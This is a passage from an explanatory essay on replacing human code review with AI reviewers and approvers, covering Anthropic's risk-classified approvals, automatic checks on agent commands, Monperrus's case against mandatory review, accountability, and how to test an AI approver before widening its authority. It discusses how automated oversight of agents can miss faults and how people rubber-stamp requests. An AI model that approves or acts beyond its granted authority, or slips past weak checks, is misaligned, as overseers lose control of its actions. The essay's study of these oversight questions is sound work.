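Anthropic has gone further in reducing human review. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the team behind the company's coding agent tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) or incidents. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and automatic reviewers check every pull request for bugs and security problems. Any finding blocks the merge until it is fixed or the discussion is closed with a stated reason. According to @IT, an AI classifier then sorts changes into categories and sets the number of human approvals.

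| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automatic checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, instructions to the AI model | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for review by another person even when the risk level doesn't require it. After the merge, Anthropic employees usually try new behaviour first, and the team then releases it in stages. The team can also turn many features off without a new release. These measures limit the harm from a missed fault, even if they don't help anyone find it in the diff.

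From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20%. The share could also have fallen because more of the changes were small and safe. And people only revert problems they notice, so an error like the refund edit could remain in the code for months without affecting the figure.

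Anthropic's process may not work as well at other organisations. Osmani, who co-wrote Anthropic's account of its reviews, had earlier pointed to another result from Faros AI's comparison of periods of high and low AI use. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the periods of high use, though the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest.

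Anthropic's position on approval has also changed. When it introduced its review tool, it said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". Claude Approvals now decides whether to approve them where the team's policy allows. Internally, Anthropic lets teams approve their own projects for launch when Claude rates the security risk as low enough.

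Anthropic has made a similar change to how single actions are approved. A coding agent can ask its user before running a command, such as one that deletes files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that an automatic check would make these decisions by default on most plans. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review mode and a full-access mode.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automatic check stopped 89%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Anthropic also reported that developers approve 97% of requests. Most commands are probably safe, so a careful user would approve them too, and the 97% alone means little. The 13.6% is much stronger evidence that people approve requests without checking them.

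Neither figure measures how well people review pull requests, because a command is usually shorter than a diff and the user has to decide at once. The experiment also comes from the company that makes the automatic check, and the two detection rates don't measure how many safe commands each method blocked. Even so, the gap is so wide that frequent requests for approval look like poor protection. Anthropic still advises users to review high-risk actions themselves, such as changes to live systems.

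### Should a person approve every change?

In ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic says most teams want a person to approve every change. One advantage is that nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous. The refund edit was in a pull request about the wording of an email, which a classifier might rate as low risk.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. It claims that agents can serve every purpose of review, such as finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. It also argues that requiring people to approve agents' code gives only the appearance of safety, because the code looks plausible and there is too much of it to check. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person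 must be legally accountable.

The paper contains no new experiment, and some of its evidence is weak. Monperrus supports the claim that reviews of agents' code become formalities by citing a Microsoft paper from 2015, years before coding agents existed. There is also some evidence against the claim. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by humans. However, their finding doesn't show whether the reviewers read the code carefully.

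Monperrus's argument that human review adds less as AI reviewers improve is better supported. In the example with 1,000 large diffs, tests leave ten faults, of which people find 3.6 and miss 6.4. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 identified about 80% of the bugs that people had caught and 64% of those they had missed. At those rates, an AI reviewer working alone would miss about 3.0 of the ten faults, and adding 400 hours of human review would catch 0.7 more, leaving 2.3.

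This calculation favors the AI reviewer because it assumes the team acts on every correct comment. It also treats all faults as equally harmful, but the few that only people find could be the most serious, especially if they break an unwritten rule.

Monperrus makes an exception for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. Such changes are hard to recognise. If the thirty-day promise exists only in the manager's memory, an AI reviewer has no reason to refer the refund edit to a person. Monperrus suggests requiring several agents to agree before approval and training them to flag uncertainty. Neither fully solves the problem, since different models often lack the same information and can be confidently wrong. Recording the promise in a test or a comment would be more effective, and would also help human reviewers.

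### Accountability and understanding

One objection to AI approval is that nobody is responsible if it causes harm. Monperrus replies that reviewers of single changes aren't well placed to scrutinize a program's effects on people, so that scrutiny belongs in planning the software and monitoring it after release. That may be true of questions such as whether to collect users' locations, but it is less convincing for accidental faults. Even if the plan for thirty-day refunds is sound, an agent can implement it incorrectly by typing `<` instead of `<=`.

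Requiring approval makes someone answerable for a change, but that alone doesn't prevent faults. Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only where a person has control. Someone who must approve two hundred diffs in two weeks can be blamed for a fault but has little chance of stopping it. Teams can instead hold the person who merges a change responsible for it, which the Claude Code team sums up as "You land it, you own it". This keeps someone accountable without requiring a second person, but it removes the independent check.

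Agarwal and colleagues studied what programmers think about these questions. They used language models to label passages in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then analyzed the labels by hand to build a theory of how AI affects review. One of its propositions is that people read more carefully when responsibility is clear. One practitioner wrote that reviews improve when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse. The theory describes what people believe, and the researchers have not tested it. Their sources also overrepresent early adopters and companies with something to sell.

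Many of these practitioners worry about losing understanding of the code. "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it", one wrote. In the theory, careful reading builds the knowledge that people need for later reviews, and shallow or automated review lets it decay. If that is right, d in the formula can change over time, because a team that stops reading its refund code will have fewer people next year who would recognise a fault in it.

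Monperrus answers that agents can explain code whenever someone asks, often better than a busy colleague. The paper accepts that teams could lose the informal conversations that pass on experience, and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. But explanations on request help only people who know to ask, and someone who has never heard of the refund rule won't ask whether it changed.

Anthropic's team doesn't expect anyone to keep a complete mental model of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). This is less radical than it sounds, because few people have ever fully understood a large program. It matters more in practice that at least one person understands each part that could do serious harm.

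Requiring human approval for everything doesn't guarantee that understanding either. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that the benefit comes from careful reading, and that a heavy workload makes people read less carefully. A rule that sends every change to a person could therefore weaken the reviews that matter most. They also propose that such a rule delays changes, while reserving human approval for important changes speeds them up.

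*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which AI systems help prepare, assign and carry out reviews but people keep the key decisions. This formally preserves human judgement, but a person who mostly supervises AI reviewers may come to accept their conclusions without checking. The paper lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the unsolved problems.

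If a team receives more changes than it can read carefully, the evidence favours using risk to decide which ones humans review. Risk is also easier to recognise than a fault. A classifier or a simple list of files can flag `refund.py` because it decides who gets money back, without the knowledge a reviewer needs to spot the fault, which is that the refund period includes the thirtieth day. The team should judge risk by what the code controls rather than by the description or length of the diff, since the refund edit changes only one character.

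A team with only a few changes a week can have someone read them all. Osmani suggests considering what happens if the code fails, how long it will remain in use and how many people need to understand it. By those criteria, a programmer testing an idea alone may need hardly any review, while a company that handles payments should keep people involved even if they find few faults.

### Testing an agent before extending its access

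Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode, which reports what it would have decided without approving anything. This is sensible, but a short trial can contain too few faults to measure the detection rate accurately. If 2% of changes are faulty, 100 changes will contain about two faults, and missing one of them would lower the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%.

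Agreement with human reviewers is a poor test of an approver as well. Suppose people reject 36% of faulty changes and no sound ones. If 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, they would reject about seven. An approver that accepted everything would agree with them 99.3% of the time while catching none of the faulty changes.

Jarmak describes a better test, with equal numbers of routine, borderline and faulty changes, for example 40 of each. A team could build the faulty group from past bugs and planted ones, including some small edits that the description doesn't mention. The estimate would still be rough, because finding 26 of 40 faults (65%) is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 78%. The team would also have to adjust the results for its normal mix of changes before estimating how many faults would get through or how many false alarms to expect.

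Jarmak advises extending an agent's authority one type of action at a time, because success at one doesn't establish that the agent is safe at another. Six months of updating documentation without trouble is little evidence of how an agent will handle refunds. Some actions should always need human approval, however well the agent performs.

A rejection doesn't always block a merge. An AI reviewer that only posts comments cannot prevent one, and neither can a human reviewer if the branch rules don't require approval. A team can test its own setup by opening a harmless pull request, rejecting it and trying to merge it.
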